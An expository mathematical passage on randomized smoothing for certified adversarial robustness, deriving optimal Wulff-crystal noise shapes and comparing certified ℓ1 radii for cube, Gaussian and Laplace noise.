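Any competitor's worst rate is therefore at least its own average, which is at least the crystal's average, which equals the crystal's worst rate.

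Combining the first two steps with the lower bound on E(S) gives an explicit limit. For every S of volume 1,

Φ ≥ (d/2) · Vol(Z)^(1/d),

where Z has the size that the recipe gives it before any rescaling. For ℓ1, Z is a cube with side 2/d, and the limit is 1, as before. For ℓ∞ in three dimensions, Z has volume 2, so the limit is 1.5 × 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.890. The rhombic dodecahedron attains it.

In the ℓ1 case, Loomis and Whitney's bound on the product of the axis shadows is stronger than this bound on their average. But Wulff's theorem works for any list of directions, and a bound on the average is enough here.

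The crystal is also the only optimal shape. Any shape with the same Φ must have an average rate as low as the crystal's, so by the uniqueness part of Wulff's theorem it is a shifted copy of the crystal, apart from differences of volume zero. The same proof works for the ℓ2 ball, which has infinitely many vertices, if we average over the sphere and use rotations as the symmetries. Yang and colleagues extend a more limited form of the result to noise whose density falls off gradually.

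### What "interchangeable" means

The fourth step of the proof uses the symmetry condition, which requires that for any two vertices of B, some linear map sends the first to the second and permutes the whole set of vertices. Such a map also permutes the segments whose sum is Z, so it sends Z to itself. Since a linear map scales all volumes by the same factor, this one must preserve volume. If it sends v to v′, it also sends the strip that a shift by v uncovers to the strip that the corresponding shift by v′ uncovers, so the two strips have equal volume.

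For ℓ1 we can swap coordinates and flip signs, and for ℓ∞ flipping signs is enough. The map doesn't have to preserve lengths or angles, so the condition also covers weighted ℓ1 norms. In the example where the attacker can move the first coordinate by 2 or the second by 1, the map that sends (x, y) to (2y, x/2) exchanges the two kinds of vertex and maps the 1.414 by 0.707 rectangle to itself.

Among the ℓp norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity, only p = 2 satisfies the condition. The balls of these norms have no flat faces, so every boundary point counts as a vertex. If p is greater than 2, the boundary has zero curvature where it crosses an axis and nonzero curvature on the diagonals. A linear map can't give curvature to a point that has none, so no linear symmetry sends an axis point to a diagonal point. The same is true if p is between 1 and 2, because the curvature is then infinite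 on the axes and finite on the diagonals.

The first three steps still hold for these norms, so the crystal still minimises the average rate. But its worst rate may be higher than its average, so another shape could have a lower worst rate. It is also unclear which average to use. Spreading the weight evenly has an obvious meaning on a sphere, but on an ℓp ball it could mean evenly by surface area, by angle or in some other way, and each choice gives a different crystal.

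### Weighting the vertices

This freedom also offers a way to repair the proof. Nothing in the first three steps requires the vertices to count equally. Suppose we give each vertex v a weight w_v, with the weights adding up to 1 and opposite vertices weighing the same. We can then define τ(n) as the weighted average of |⟨n, v⟩| and build the matching crystal, Z_w. For any S with the same volume as Z_w,

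Φ(S) ≥ weighted average of g(S, v) ≥ weighted average of g(Z_w, v).

If every vertex with positive weight is a worst direction for Z_w, the last quantity equals Φ(Z_w), so Z_w is optimal and no symmetry is needed. Vertices with zero weight may have lower rates, but not higher ones.

For example, if an attacker in two dimensions can change one coordinate by 1 or both by 0.75, the ball B is an octagon with four vertices on the axes and four on the diagonals. All eight lie on the ℓp ball with p ≈ 2.41, and no linear symmetry of B maps an axis vertex to a diagonal one. With equal weights, the crystal of area 1 has a rate of 1.104 at the axis vertices and 1.160 at the diagonal ones, so its Φ is 1.160.

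Diagonal shifts do more damage, so we should give the diagonal vertices more weight. If each diagonal vertex has weight 1/7 and each axis vertex has weight 3/28, the rates become equal at 1.134. Every vertex is now a worst direction, so this crystal is optimal. The improvement over equal weights is only about 2%, but it shows that the equal-weight crystal isn't always the best shape when the vertices aren't interchangeable.

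Suitable weights exist for every norm whose ball is a polytope. We can find them by maximizing the volume of Z_w before rescaling. Increasing the weight of a vertex v lengthens the crystal's segment in that direction, which increases the volume at a rate of 2g(Z_w, v). If a vertex with positive weight had a lower rate than another vertex, shifting a little weight from the first to the second would increase the volume. This is impossible at the maximum, so only worst directions have positive weight. In the octagon example, the better weights raise the volume from 1.281 to 1.286.

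The same argument applies to an ℓp norm if we replace the finite list of weights with a probability distribution over the boundary of B. Every ℓp norm therefore has an optimal crystal, although the argument gives no formula for it.

In two dimensions, the optimal shape is the dual ball turned by 90 degrees. The shadow along v is a width measured at right angles to v, and the dual ball's extent in the direction n is the attacker's norm of n, so the turned dual ball has the same rate for every v on the boundary of B. Every symmetric convex figure in the plane is also a sum of segments or a limit of such sums, so the turned dual ball is the crystal of some weighting, and it is optimal. For ℓp norms, this turn leaves the dual ball unchanged, so the dual-ball guess is correct for every ℓp norm in the plane.

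In higher dimensions the shadow's size is an area or a volume, and we generally have to search for the weights numerically. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, Vol(Z_w)^(1/d) is a concave function of the weights, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. But the exact volume formula sums a determinant over every choice of d segments, so this is practical only in low dimensions or when symmetry leaves few weights to choose.

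## Choosing how the density falls off from the centre

Uniform noise stops at a sharp edge, while Gaussian and Laplace noise thin out gradually. To extend their result to gradual noises, Yang and colleagues treat a density as a stack of uniform layers and show that every layer should be a Wulff crystal. This doesn't determine how fast the layers should shrink. In high dimensions, the rate matters very little for inputs with ρ near one half, as long as nearly all noise vectors have about the same size.

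### A density as a stack of layers

Let U_t be the superlevel set of the density q at height t. We can picture q as a pile of thin sheets, where the sheet at height t covers U_t and has thickness dt. The height of the pile at each point is the density there, and the total volume of the pile is 1.

When an attacker shifts the input by a small amount rv, every sheet also shifts by rv. The sheet at height t covers new volume at the rate g(U_t, v), the same rate as in the proof for single sets. Adding these rates over all the sheets gives the total rate at which density rises, counting only the points where it rises.

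A region gains the most if it contains all of those points and none of the points where the density falls. Usually no region of the required probability does this exactly. But suppose the density is even, meaning q(x) = q(−x). The points where it rises are then the mirror image of the points where it falls, so both sets have the same probability. A region of probability 1/2 can therefore contain one set and exclude the other, which gives

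Φ(1/2) = max over vertices v of B, of ∫ g(U_t, v) dt.

When the density q has a gradient, the coarea formula converts an integral over points into integrals over level sets. Integrating a function times the magnitude of q's gradient over all of space gives the same result as integrating the function over each level set of q and then over the values of q.

### The best shape for every layer

As in the proof for single sets, the worst vertex is at least as bad as the average, which is half the surface energy. So

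Φ(1/2) ≥ ½ ∫ E(U_t) dt.

We replace each U_t with a crystal of the same volume, centred at the origin. By Wulff's theorem, this never increases a sheet's energy. Higher sheets have smaller volumes, so their crystals fit inside the ones below and the new pile is again a probability density. By symmetry, the two sides of the inequality are equal for the new density.

The exact statement is Theorem G.20 in the paper, which requires B to be a full-dimensional polytope, symmetric around the origin, with interchangeable vertices. The starting density q₀ must be regular, meaning it has a gradient, at least in a weak sense that allows kinks, and the gradient has a finite integral. Then, among all even, regular densities level-equivalent to q₀, the one whose superlevel sets are concentric scaled copies of the Wulff crystal has the smallest Φ(1/2).

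Laplace noise is regular despite its kinks, but uniform noise is not, because its density jumps at the edge. Theorem H.15 therefore replaces "regular" with "of bounded variation", which allows jumps as long as the density's total rise and fall is finite. Uniform noise over any set of finite perimeter satisfies this. The other conditions and the conclusion stay the same.

The restriction to even noise matters, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the noise have density e^(−x) for positive x and zero elsewhere. Then Φ(1/2) = 1/2. The level-equivalent even density is e^(−2|x|), which has Φ(1/2) = 1, so the lopsided noise does better than the noise that the theorem selects. The even density peaks at its median, so a region of probability 1/2 can have its boundary where the density is highest. The lopsided density peaks at one end instead. The lopsided noise is also more spread out, and uniform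 noise does better than both at equal σ.

### What the theorem leaves open

The certified radius is the integral of 1/Φ(p) from p = 1 − ρ to p = 1/2. The theorem covers only the endpoint p = 1/2, so it concerns inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right.

Laplace noise shows how much can change further from one half. In 3,072 dimensions, the level-equivalent cubic noise has density proportional to e^(−‖x‖∞/μ), where μ is about 1/1,132 of the Laplace scale λ. We can compare their growth rates against an ℓ1 attacker:

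- For Laplace noise, a small shift along an axis raises the density by the same proportion everywhere on one side of the centre. A region on that side gains in proportion to its own probability, so Φ(p) = p/λ for p up to 1/2.
- For the cubic noise, the shift changes the density only where the shifted coordinate is the largest one in absolute value. Only 1/(2d) of the probability lies where the density rises, so a larger region gains nothing by being larger. Φ(p) is then constant at 1/(2dμ), or about 0.184/λ, for all p from 1/(2d) to 1/2.

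At p = 1/2, cubic noise has a much lower rate than Laplace noise, 0.184/λ against 0.5/λ. Below p = 0.184, Laplace noise has the lower rate. Using these rates, Laplace noise certifies a larger radius than cubic noise once ρ exceeds about 0.96. The theorem is still correct, but it does not cover such confident inputs.

Level-equivalence also limits which noises the theorem can compare. The superlevel sets of uniform noise all have the same volume, while those of Laplace noise shrink steadily with height, so no choice of scales makes the two noises level-equivalent. The theorem ranks Laplace noise below a cubic exponential noise, and uniform noise over a cross-polytope below uniform noise over a cube. Ranking uniform cubic noise against Laplace noise also requires comparing two cubic noises that fall off differently.

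Nor does level-equivalence fix σ, which is about 11% larger for the cubic counterpart of Laplace noise.

### How fast a crystal-shaped density should fall

Yang and colleagues make this comparison in Theorem G.21, which they also extend to densities of bounded variation. Let ‖x‖_Z be the crystal norm, the factor by which we must scale the crystal Z for its surface to reach x. For ℓ1 we can take Z to be the cube with corners at ±1, and the crystal norm is then ‖x‖∞. If the density depends only on ‖x‖_Z and there are at least two dimensions, then

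Φ(1/2) ≥ (d − 1)C / E‖δ‖_Z.

The constant C depends only on the crystal. It is half the average of |⟨n, v⟩| over the surface of Z, where n is the gradient of the crystal norm and v is any vertex of B.

The proof has three steps:

1. Write the density as proportional to e^(−ψ(r)), where r = ‖x‖_Z. A small shift changes it in proportion to the slope of ψ, so Φ(1/2) = C × E|ψ′(r)|.
2. The surface of a crystal grows as r^(d−1), so the size r of a noise vector has density proportional to r^(d−1) e^(−ψ(r)). Integrating by parts gives E[ψ′(r)] = (d − 1) E[1/r]. If the density never rises on the way out, ψ′ is never negative, so Φ(1/2) = (d − 1)C × E[1/r]. If it does rise somewhere, Φ(1/2) is larger than this.
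3. The average of 1/r is at least 1 divided by the average of r, with equality only if r is constant.

No density can satisfy the last condition exactly, because all the noise would have to lie on a single surface. But in high dimensions most of a crystal's volume is near its surface, and common noise distributions come very close to satisfying it. For Gaussian noise against an ℓ2 attacker, where the crystal is a ball, E[r] × E[1/r] is about 1 + 1/(2d). At d = 3,072, Gaussian noise misses the bound by a factor of only 1.00016.

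Uniform cubic noise comes closer still. Against ℓ1, only two of the cube's 2d faces point along any given axis, so C = 1/(2d). If the cube has half-width λ, the average of ‖δ‖∞ is λd/(d + 1), and the lower bound is

(d − 1)(d + 1) / (2d²λ) = (1 − 1/d²) / (2λ).

The true value is 1/(2λ), which is the area of the cube's projection divided by the cube's volume. The bound is too low by a fraction 1/d², about one part in ten million for CIFAR-10.

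Going slightly beyond the theorem, we can show that at equal σ, uniform noise is exactly the best choice for ρ near one half among crystal-shaped densities that never increase away from the centre. Any such density is a mixture of uniform noises over crystals of different sizes s. For this mixture, Φ(1/2) is proportional to the average of 1/s, and σ to the root-mean-square of s. The product of these two averages is smallest when s is constant, which is the case of uniform noise.

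The table below shows that the fall-off usually matters little. It uses the formulas that Yang and colleagues derive for cubic noise against ℓ1, evaluated at d = 3,072 and equal σ. The variation is the standard deviation of ‖δ‖∞ divided by its mean.

| Density, with s = ‖x‖∞/λ | Variation in noise size | Φ(1/2), uniform = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant up to s = 1 (uniform) | 0.03% | 1 |
| e^(−s²) | 1.3% | 1.0002 |
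| e^(−s) | 1.8% | 1.0005 |
| s^(−2972) e^(−s) | 10% | 1.015 |
| (1 + s)^(−d−100) | 10% | 1.016 |
| (1 + s)^(−d−10) | 35% | 1.18 |
| s^(−3070) e^(−s) | 71% | 2.45 |

Nearly all of the advantage of uniform noise over Laplace noise comes from the shape of the level sets. Replacing Laplace noise with exponential noise whose level sets are cubes divides Φ(1/2) by 2.71, or by 2.45 once we rescale to equal σ. Switching from that to uniform noise improves Φ(1/2) by another 0.05%.

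### Concentration and tails

The theorems cover only ρ near one half, so Yang and colleagues also computed certified radii across a range of ρ, with d = 3,072 and σ = 1. They drew several rules of thumb from the curves. These are observations, although the formula for Φ(1/2) explains some of them.

Noises that concentrate near the same level set have nearly the same radii, and among concentrated noises the shape of the level set matters most. A noise can concentrate near a shape that differs from its own level sets. For example, Yang and colleagues tested noise whose coordinates are drawn independently from a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. When the distribution's power is large, this noise concentrates near a cross-polytope in high dimensions and gives the same radii as Laplace noise.

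Noises that don't concentrate do worse. The fourth and last rows of the table match two of the curves. With a factor of s^(−2972), the radii are almost the same as for plain e^(−s), but with s^(−3070) they are much smaller. The volume of a cube grows as the 3,072nd power of its width, so even a factor of s^(−2972) leaves almost no noise near the centre. The size of the noise starts to vary widely only when the exponent nearly cancels this growth. Small noise vectors then reduce the radii more than large ones increase them, because Φ(1/2) depends on the average of 1/r.

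A fatter tail can increase the radius at high ρ, provided the noise stays concentrated. The ℓ1 radius for uniform cubic noise can't exceed the cube's half-width, whereas the radius for e^(−‖x‖∞/λ) grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. In practice this advantage is tiny. Below ρ = 1 − 1/(2d), the formula for the exponential noise is a straight line in ρ, just like the one for uniform noise:

R = 2dλ(ρ − 1/2)

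The tail therefore affects the radius only between this point, which is 0.99984 for CIFAR-10, and the sampling limit of about 0.99993. Within that range, the formula's extra term adds less than 0.1% to the radius. When Yang and colleagues trained networks with these cubic noises, those that fall off gradually only matched uniform noise.

### The dispute over spikes at the centre

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the concentration of Gaussian noise in high dimensions is a defect. Almost all of the noise lies in a thin shell, which for CIFAR-10 has a radius of about 55σ. The classifier therefore almost never receives a lightly perturbed copy of the image, although such copies are the easiest to classify.

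They support this with a lower bound on the correct class's probability after a shift v:

max over a ≥ 0 of [a·ρ − ∫ max(0, a·q(z) − q(z − v)) dz]

The term a·ρ rewards accuracy under noise. The integral measures how far the shifted noise differs from the original, and it depends on the noise and the shift but not on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good noise should lie close to the centre, to raise ρ, and have a long tail, to keep the integral small. For an ℓ2 attacker they propose the density

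q(z) ∝ ‖z‖₂^(−k) exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ₁²)),

which has a spike at the origin. Here σ₁ is a scale parameter, and k = 0 gives Gaussian noise.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in 100 dimensions, where the length of a Gaussian noise vector with σ₁ = 1 has mean 10 and variance 0.5. Halving σ₁ halves the mean length but cuts the variance to a quarter. Raising k to 75 instead also halves the mean length but leaves the variance almost unchanged. They count the preserved variance as preserved robustness.

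For ρ near one half, this is a mistake. The variance here is that of the noise vector's length, not the spread of the noise itself. By the formula for Φ(1/2), of two round noises with the same mean length, the one whose length varies more has the higher growth rate. Here the spiked noise is about 1.5% worse than the narrower Gaussian.

Zhang and colleagues took networks that others had trained with Gaussian noise, certified them with spiked noise without retraining, and reported better certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with k = 500, accuracy rose from 43% to 46% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, from 23% to 25% at radius 1, and from 8% to 9% at radius 2.25. A similar spike added to Laplace noise raised accuracy at ℓ1 radius 1 from 30% to 34%.

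However, these experiments hardly test the soap-bubble argument. Zhang and colleagues chose σ₁ so that the spiked noise had the same mean length as the Gaussian noise it replaced, so it is no closer to the image on average. At k = 500, its length varies by 1.4% instead of 1.3%, its Φ(1/2) is about 0.003% higher, and the probability of any event differs by at most about 0.04 between the two. It's hard to see how such a small change could gain three percentage points. The certification procedure may explain part of the gain, since Zhang and colleagues used simulation and a numerical search for the spiked noise, while the Gaussian baseline has an exact formula.

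Yang and colleagues reject what they call the "soap-bubble hypothesis". In their curves, a spike at the origin only ever reduces the radius. But the curves compare noises at the same ρ, and Zhang and colleagues expect a spike to raise ρ, so the curves alone don't settle the matter. As stronger evidence, Yang and colleagues trained and certified networks against ℓ2 attacks using spiked round noise. After tuning the spike, they matched the results of Gaussian noise but did not surpass them.

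They also tested whether a network trained on one noise does better on another that looks easier to remove. At σ = 0.5, every network they tried had its best ordinary accuracy on the noise it was trained with. Zhang and colleagues' results for larger spikes are consistent with this. At k = 2,000, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell to 56%, below the 60% for Gaussian noise, although at radius 2 it was 12%, above the 10% for Gaussian noise.

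## Deriving the ℓ1 radius and comparing cube, Gaussian and Laplace noise

Yang and colleagues give two methods for converting the growth rate Φ into a certified radius. Against an ℓ1 attacker, the resulting formulas are short enough to compare by hand. At equal σ, uniform noise over a cube certifies a larger radius than Gaussian or Laplace noise until ρ reaches about 0.93, and soon after that it certifies a smaller radius than either.

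### From growth rate to radius

As an attacker moves the input in a straight line, the probability p of a wrong answer can never rise faster than Φ(p) per unit of distance. Each small rise dp therefore takes a distance of at least dp/Φ(p), which gives the radius used in the previous section:

R = ∫ dp/Φ(p), from p = 1 − ρ to p = 1/2

A speed limit that varies along a road sets a minimum travel time in the same way. Yang and colleagues call this the differential method and describe it as a vast generalisation of an argument Salman and colleagues used for Gaussian noise in 2019.

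To find Φ, we write the density as proportional to e^(−ψ). When the noise moves a short distance in the direction v, the density at a point δ rises by a fraction proportional to ⟨v, ∇ψ(δ)⟩. As in Neyman and Pearson's construction, we fill a region with the points where this fraction is largest until the region's probability reaches p. Φ(p) is the rate at which the region's probability increases as the noise moves, for the vertex v of B that makes this rate largest.

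Noise with a sharp edge needs one more term. Just beyond the edge, the density is zero before the move and positive after it, so a region can include all these points without using any of its probability p. The extra term is therefore the same for every p. For uniform noise it is the only term, because the density is constant everywhere else.

The method gives a safe radius, but not always the largest one. At each point in the move, it assumes that the wrong answers fill the worst region for that point, whereas a real base classifier's wrong answers fill the same region throughout. The radius is exact if a single region stays the worst throughout the move.

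### The level set method

The level set method works with the whole shift at once. For a shift v and a threshold κ, the worst-case region from the Neyman–Pearson lemma contains the points where the shifted density is at least 1/κ times the original. On the level set of height t, these points lie inside the shifted superlevel set of height t/κ. If the level sets are balls or cubes, we can calculate how much of each one lies in the region and integrate over t, which gives the region's probability before and after the shift. A computer then searches for the κ that makes the probability after the shift exactly 1/2. The probability before the shift is then 1 − ρ for that shift, and repeating this for many shift lengths produces a table of radii.

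The result is exact for the chosen direction, but it is a valid certificate only if we know that this direction is the worst, which usually requires a lot of symmetry. The differential method covers many more noises and often gives a formula instead of a table. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods for round noise with density proportional to e^(−√d·‖x‖₂). The differential radius was very slightly too small in 2 and 4 dimensions, and they could not tell the curves apart in 32 or 1,024 dimensions.

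Both methods improve on an earlier general approach by Dvijotham and colleagues, which certifies against every distribution within a certain statistical divergence of the original noise. These distributions include the shifted noises, but also many that no attacker can produce, so the certified radii are usually smaller than they need to be. Using enough divergences of the right kind would remove this shortfall, but Dvijotham and colleagues found these hard to estimate and used them only for Gaussian noise.

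### The three radii

For uniform noise over the cube [−λ, λ]^d, Φ is 1/(2λ) for every p, as before, so

R = 2λ(ρ − 1/2).

The dimension has dropped out. We can also confirm that this radius is exact without the differential method. For a shift v with no coordinate larger than 2λ, the old and new cubes share a fraction

(1 − |v₁|/2λ) × … × (1 − |v_d|/2λ)

of their volume. This product is never less than 1 − ‖v‖₁/(2λ), and it equals that number when v lies along an axis. An attacker with ℓ1 budget r can therefore uncover a fraction r/(2λ) of the cube and no more.

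For Laplace noise with scale λ, the rate from the previous section is Φ(p) = p/λ for p up to 1/2, so

R = λ ln(1/(2(1 − ρ))).

In the worst case, the probability of a wrong answer grows exponentially, by a factor of e^(r/λ) over a distance r. If λ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, it rises from 0.1 to 0.5 over a distance of ln 5, or 1.61. Growth at the p = 1/2 rate throughout would give a distance of only 0.8, so that rate poorly predicts the radius of a confident input. Zhang and colleagues derived the same formula differently, from their lower bound on the correct class's probability.

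For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues' radius is

R = σ·z(ρ),

where z(ρ) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability ρ. They proved it for ℓ2, but it holds unchanged for ℓ1. A shift of ℓ1 size r has Euclidean length at most r, and exactly r if it lies along an axis.

All three formulas are cases of one theorem. If the coordinates of the noise are drawn independently from the same symmetric, log-concave density, then the ℓ1 radius R is the ρ-quantile of a single coordinate, which is the value that coordinate stays below with probability ρ. For the uniform distribution on [−λ, λ], R is 2λ(ρ − 1/2).

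The density of one coordinate is proportional to e^(−φ), where φ is convex. When the noise moves along the first axis, the density rises in proportion to φ′(δ₁), which never decreases as δ₁ grows. The worst region is therefore a half-space, δ₁ > c, with c chosen to give it probability p. Integrating the rise over this half-space shows that Φ(p) is the density of one coordinate at c. So dp/Φ(p) is the distance c moves when p changes by dp, and the radius is the total distance from the median, 0, to the ρ-quantile.

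This also shows that the radius is exact. As the noise moves, the worst region remains a half-space with the same orientation, so a classifier that depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds a threshold reaches the bound throughout.

Noise with fatter tails than Laplace's does not follow this pattern. One example has independent coordinates, each with density proportional to e^(−√(|x|/λ)). Proportionally, this density falls fastest near the centre, so the worst region for a tiny shift is a thin slab beside the centre instead of a half-space. For larger shifts, this slab is no longer the worst region, and the differential method becomes loose. At ρ = 0.99, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a radius of only 0.26σ. A crude argument gives a much larger radius for shifts along a single axis. A shift of r multiplies the density by at most e^(√(r/λ)), so a probability of 0.01 cannot reach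 0.5 until r is at least 1.40σ.

### Comparing the noises at equal σ

Uniform cubic noise has λ = √3·σ, and Laplace noise has λ = σ/√2. Substituting these into the formulas gives the radii below, in units of σ.

| ρ | Cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
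| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

Near ρ = 1/2, the radius grows by 3.46σ per unit of ρ for the cube, 2.51σ for Gaussian noise and 1.41σ for Laplace noise. The cube falls behind Gaussian noise at about ρ = 0.933, where both certify 1.50σ, and behind Laplace noise at about 0.943. Laplace noise overtakes Gaussian noise at about 0.954 and gives the largest radius of the three only above that value.

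The order reverses because Gaussian and Laplace noise have higher growth rates than the cube near p = 1/2 but lower ones at small p. With σ = 1, the cube's rate Φ is 0.289 at every p. The Gaussian rate is 0.399 at p = 1/2 and drops below the cube's when p is less than about 0.21. The Laplace rate is 0.707 at p = 1/2 and drops below the cube's at about p = 0.20. An attacker who starts from p = 0.01 therefore makes slow progress at first against Gaussian or Laplace noise, which adds a lot of distance, while against the cube they advance at the same rate throughout.

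Cubic noise cannot certify an ℓ1 radius larger than the cube's half-width, λ = 1.73σ, and no better proof could raise this limit. Suppose the base classifier is right everywhere inside the noise cube and wrong everywhere outside it. Then ρ = 1, but a shift of λ along an axis moves half the noise outside the original cube, where the classifier is wrong. To certify an ℓ1 radius of 4, cubic noise therefore needs a σ of at least 2.31, however good the network is. At the sampling limit of about ρ = 0.99993, Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 3.8σ and Laplace noise 6.3σ.

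When ρ is close to 1, noise with even fatter tails than Laplace noise may give larger ℓ1 radii. *UniCR* (2022) searches for the best noise with density proportional to e^(−|x/α|^β), where β = 1 is Laplace noise, and reports larger radii for β below 1 at these values of ρ.

Because a user can choose σ, the importance of the crossovers depends on how ρ changes with σ. Suppose that for some image ρ = 1 − σ/2 under all three noises. With the best σ for each, the cube certifies a radius of 0.43, Gaussian noise 0.34 and Laplace noise 0.26. The cube does best at σ = 0.5, where ρ is only 0.75, so the high-ρ part of the table doesn't affect this comparison. If ρ instead stays at 0.99 until σ = 1 and then collapses, the radii are 1.70, 2.33 and 2.77, and the cube comes last. Real networks also learn to handle some noises better than others, so we can't tell from the formulas alone which noise certifies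 more images.

### Why equal volume gives different ratios

The cube's lead over the ball and the cross-polytope is smaller at equal σ than at equal volume because the shapes spread their volume differently. For uniform noise over a shape of volume 1, the high-dimensional limits are:

| Shape | Φ against ℓ1 | σ | Slope of R/σ, which is 1/(σΦ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 0.289 | 3.46 |
| Ball | 1.649 | 0.242 | 2.51 |
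| Cross-polytope | 2.718 | 0.260 | 1.41 |

The ball is the most compact shape of a given volume, so it has the smallest σ and gains the most relative to the other shapes when we compare them at equal σ instead of equal volume.

The last column is identical to the slopes for cube, Gaussian and Laplace noise because, in high dimensions, Gaussian noise concentrates near the surface of a ball and Laplace noise near the surface of a cross-polytope.

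The ratios depend on the measure of spread. If we match the noises by the average absolute size of a coordinate, the cube's advantage near ρ = 1/2 shrinks to a factor of 4/π ≈ 1.27 over Gaussian noise and 2 over Laplace noise, and both crossovers move down to about ρ = 0.90. σ is computed from squared values, which give more weight to rare large ones, so matching by σ puts Laplace noise at the greatest disadvantage and the cube at the least.

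### How close the cube comes to the best possible radius

We can derive an upper limit on the ℓ1 radius for any noise in a very large class. Cube noise reaches this limit over most of the range where it gives a larger radius than Gaussian and Laplace noise.

The limit comes from the half-space classifier again. Suppose the base classifier is right when the first coordinate of its input is below some threshold and wrong otherwise. Place the threshold so that the noise stays below it with probability ρ. If the noise is symmetric, moving the input along the first axis by the ρ-quantile of δ₁ brings the correct class down to one half. This classifier is one of those that a certificate from ρ alone must cover. So for any symmetric noise, whether or not its coordinates are independent,

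R ≤ the ρ-quantile of δ_i, for every coordinate i.

A large radius thus requires every coordinate to exceed R with probability at least 1 − ρ. For a fixed variance, there is a limit to how likely such large values can be. Gauss found the limit in 1823 for unimodal distributions, whose density has a single peak and falls away on both sides. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof and the one-sided form that we need here. If X is symmetric and unimodal with standard deviation σ, then

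- P(X ≥ vσ) ≤ ½(1 − v/√3) for v up to 2/√3 ≈ 1.15
- P(X ≥ vσ) ≤ 2/(9v²) for larger v.

The proof uses the fact that every unimodal distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions that all start from the peak. If c > v, a uniform variable on [0, c] exceeds v with probability 1 − v/c, which is concave in c. By Jensen's inequality, replacing all the components wider than v with a single component of their average width never lowers the probability of exceeding v. The best mixture is therefore one uniform distribution, possibly with a point mass at the peak.

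To apply the inequality, note that σ² is the average of the coordinates' variances, so at least one coordinate has variance σ² or less. Setting R = vσ and requiring this coordinate to exceed R with probability at least 1 − ρ gives

R ≤ 2√3·σ(ρ − 1/2) for ρ up to 5/6.

This equals the cube's radius, so uniform noise over a cube is optimal at fixed σ for every ρ between 1/2 and 5/6, among all noises whose individual coordinates are symmetric and unimodal.

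Most of the noises discussed so far belong to this class. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, if a density's superlevel sets are convex and symmetric about the origin, each coordinate has a symmetric, unimodal distribution. This covers Gaussian and Laplace noise, and any crystal-shaped noise whose density never increases away from the centre. The result covers a range of ρ and allows comparisons between noises that are not level-equivalent, unlike Yang and colleagues' theorem, which covers a single endpoint and only level-equivalent noises. But the result applies only to ℓ1 and requires unimodality.

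Assuming symmetry but not unimodality gives the weaker limit R ≤ σ/√(2(1 − ρ)), which is 1.58σ at ρ = 0.8, compared with the cube's 1.04σ. The distribution that attains this limit has all its probability at three points, so it would be useless as noise: even a tiny shift moves all three points to places that had probability zero. A better noise with several peaks might still exist, but nothing in this argument suggests that one does.

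Above ρ = 5/6, the other branch of Gauss's inequality applies, and the cap becomes

R ≤ (2/3)σ/√(2(1 − ρ)).

The cube now falls short of the cap, slightly at first and then by a lot. The table compares the two, in units of σ, with a better noise whose coordinates are independent and follow a Laplace distribution cut off at ±w. This noise has a concave log-density, so its radius is again the ρ-quantile of one coordinate. It includes the uniform cube (no decay before the cutoff) and Laplace noise (no cutoff) as special cases, so we can tune it to do at least as well as either at each ρ.

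| ρ | Cube | Best truncated Laplace | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.85 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.49 |
| 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.78 | 4.71 |

At ρ = 0.95, the best cut is at about 2.6σ and gives a radius of 1.76σ, which also exceeds the 1.64σ of Gaussian noise. So the optimality among additive noises that Levine and Feizi mention holds, at equal σ, up to ρ = 5/6 but fails at 0.95.

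For ρ above 5/6, the true optimum lies between the last two columns, probably well below the cap. The only distribution that attains Gauss's bound in this range has a lump of probability exactly at zero and spreads the rest uniformly. The lump has probability 6ρ − 5, which is 0.7 at ρ = 0.95, so this noise leaves the input coordinate unchanged 70% of the time. After any shift, that 70% lands on values that had probability zero before, and the base classifier may be wrong on all of them. The certified radius is then zero, as it is whenever ρ is 0.9 or more.

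The cap also assumes that the certificate uses only ρ. A half-space classifier switches abruptly from right to wrong, which a network with a bounded rate of change cannot do. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a bound on this rate, the Lipschitz constant, to the derivative argument for Gaussian noise. The worst classifier then changes along a ramp instead of a step, and the certified radius is at least as large as before.

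### What the cube protects that Gaussian noise does not

A result from differential privacy gives another way to see why the cube is optimal. Geng, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Noise-Adding Mechanism in Additive Differential Privacy*, consider noise that hides a single number, such as the answer to a database query. Changing the number by up to Δ must change the probability of any event by at most a fixed amount a. They look for the noise that minimizes loss under this constraint, among symmetric noises whose density never increases away from zero.

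For such noise, Geng and colleagues show that the event most affected is a half-line. Its probability changes by the probability that the noise lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so the requirement is that this probability be at most a. Uniform noise minimizes the variance when a is at most 2/3. For larger a, the best noise has a positive probability of being exactly zero, as in the extreme case of Gauss's inequality. They believe their result holds without the condition that the noise is never denser further out, but they haven't proved this.

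For smoothing, we could impose the same requirement with a = ρ − 1/2, because the probability of a wrong answer that starts at 1 − ρ has to rise by that much to reach one half. This a never exceeds 1/2, so uniform noise would be the best choice at every ρ, with the same radius as before, 2λ(ρ − 1/2). But the radius certified with Gaussian noise at ρ = 0.99 would be only 1.32σ, instead of 2.33σ.

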